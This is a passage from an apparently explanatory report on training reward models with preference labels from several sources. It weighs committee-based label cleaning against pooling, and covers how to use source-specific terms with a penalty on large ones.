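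The results were not stable, however. When Yeh and Li removed only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs on which all six reward models disagreed with the label, the score fell to 3.273, far below the uncleaned result. Removing a larger set that included these pairs had raised it to 8.478. Bad labels alone can't easily explain both results, so some of the differences may come from chance variation in training.

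A more basic risk of using committee cleaning on data from several sources is that it favours the committee's standard and may remove or reverse the labels of annotators who really want something different. Skywork's filters carry the same risk of favouring one standard. GPT-4o and another reward model did most of the judging in these experiments, so the gains may partly reflect closer agreement with models of that kind. Before cleaning, a developer who has source records should check whether the flagged pairs come mostly from one source.

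### When pooling is still the better choice

Pooling works well when the sources are small and have similar standards. If a source has 25 labels on pairs of one kind, the preference rate estimated from those labels has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the source's true rate differs from the pooled rate by 5 points, the pooled rate is usually the better estimate. With 400 labels, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and the source's own estimate is usually better.

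Pooling probably suits OpenAI's contractors, since reward models lost only 2.8 points of accuracy on people whose labels they had not trained on. Ramesh and colleagues say their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult.

Better training can improve a pooled model even without source labels. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, one of the largest collections of preference pairs. Preserving the model's ability to generate text raised accuracy on an outside test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 70.3% to 78.7%, while averaging the scores of three ordinary reward models raised it to 72.2%. Like ANCHOR, such methods can't identify which standard a new group of users wants. Distributional preference learning can at least show that the pooled labels conflict.

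The overlap set is a more direct guide. If the two sources appear to differ only in noise there, pooling or a reliability factor should be enough. If they seem to apply different standards, the developer needs to add a source-specific term or deliberately choose one standard.

A developer can also compromise between one pooled score and a separate score for each source by including source-specific terms and penalising large ones. The score for a source with 25 labels then stays close to the pooled score, while the score for a source with thousands of labels can move away from it if that source's annotators consistently disagree with the rest. The developer can choose the strength of the penalty by testing on held-out pairs from each source.
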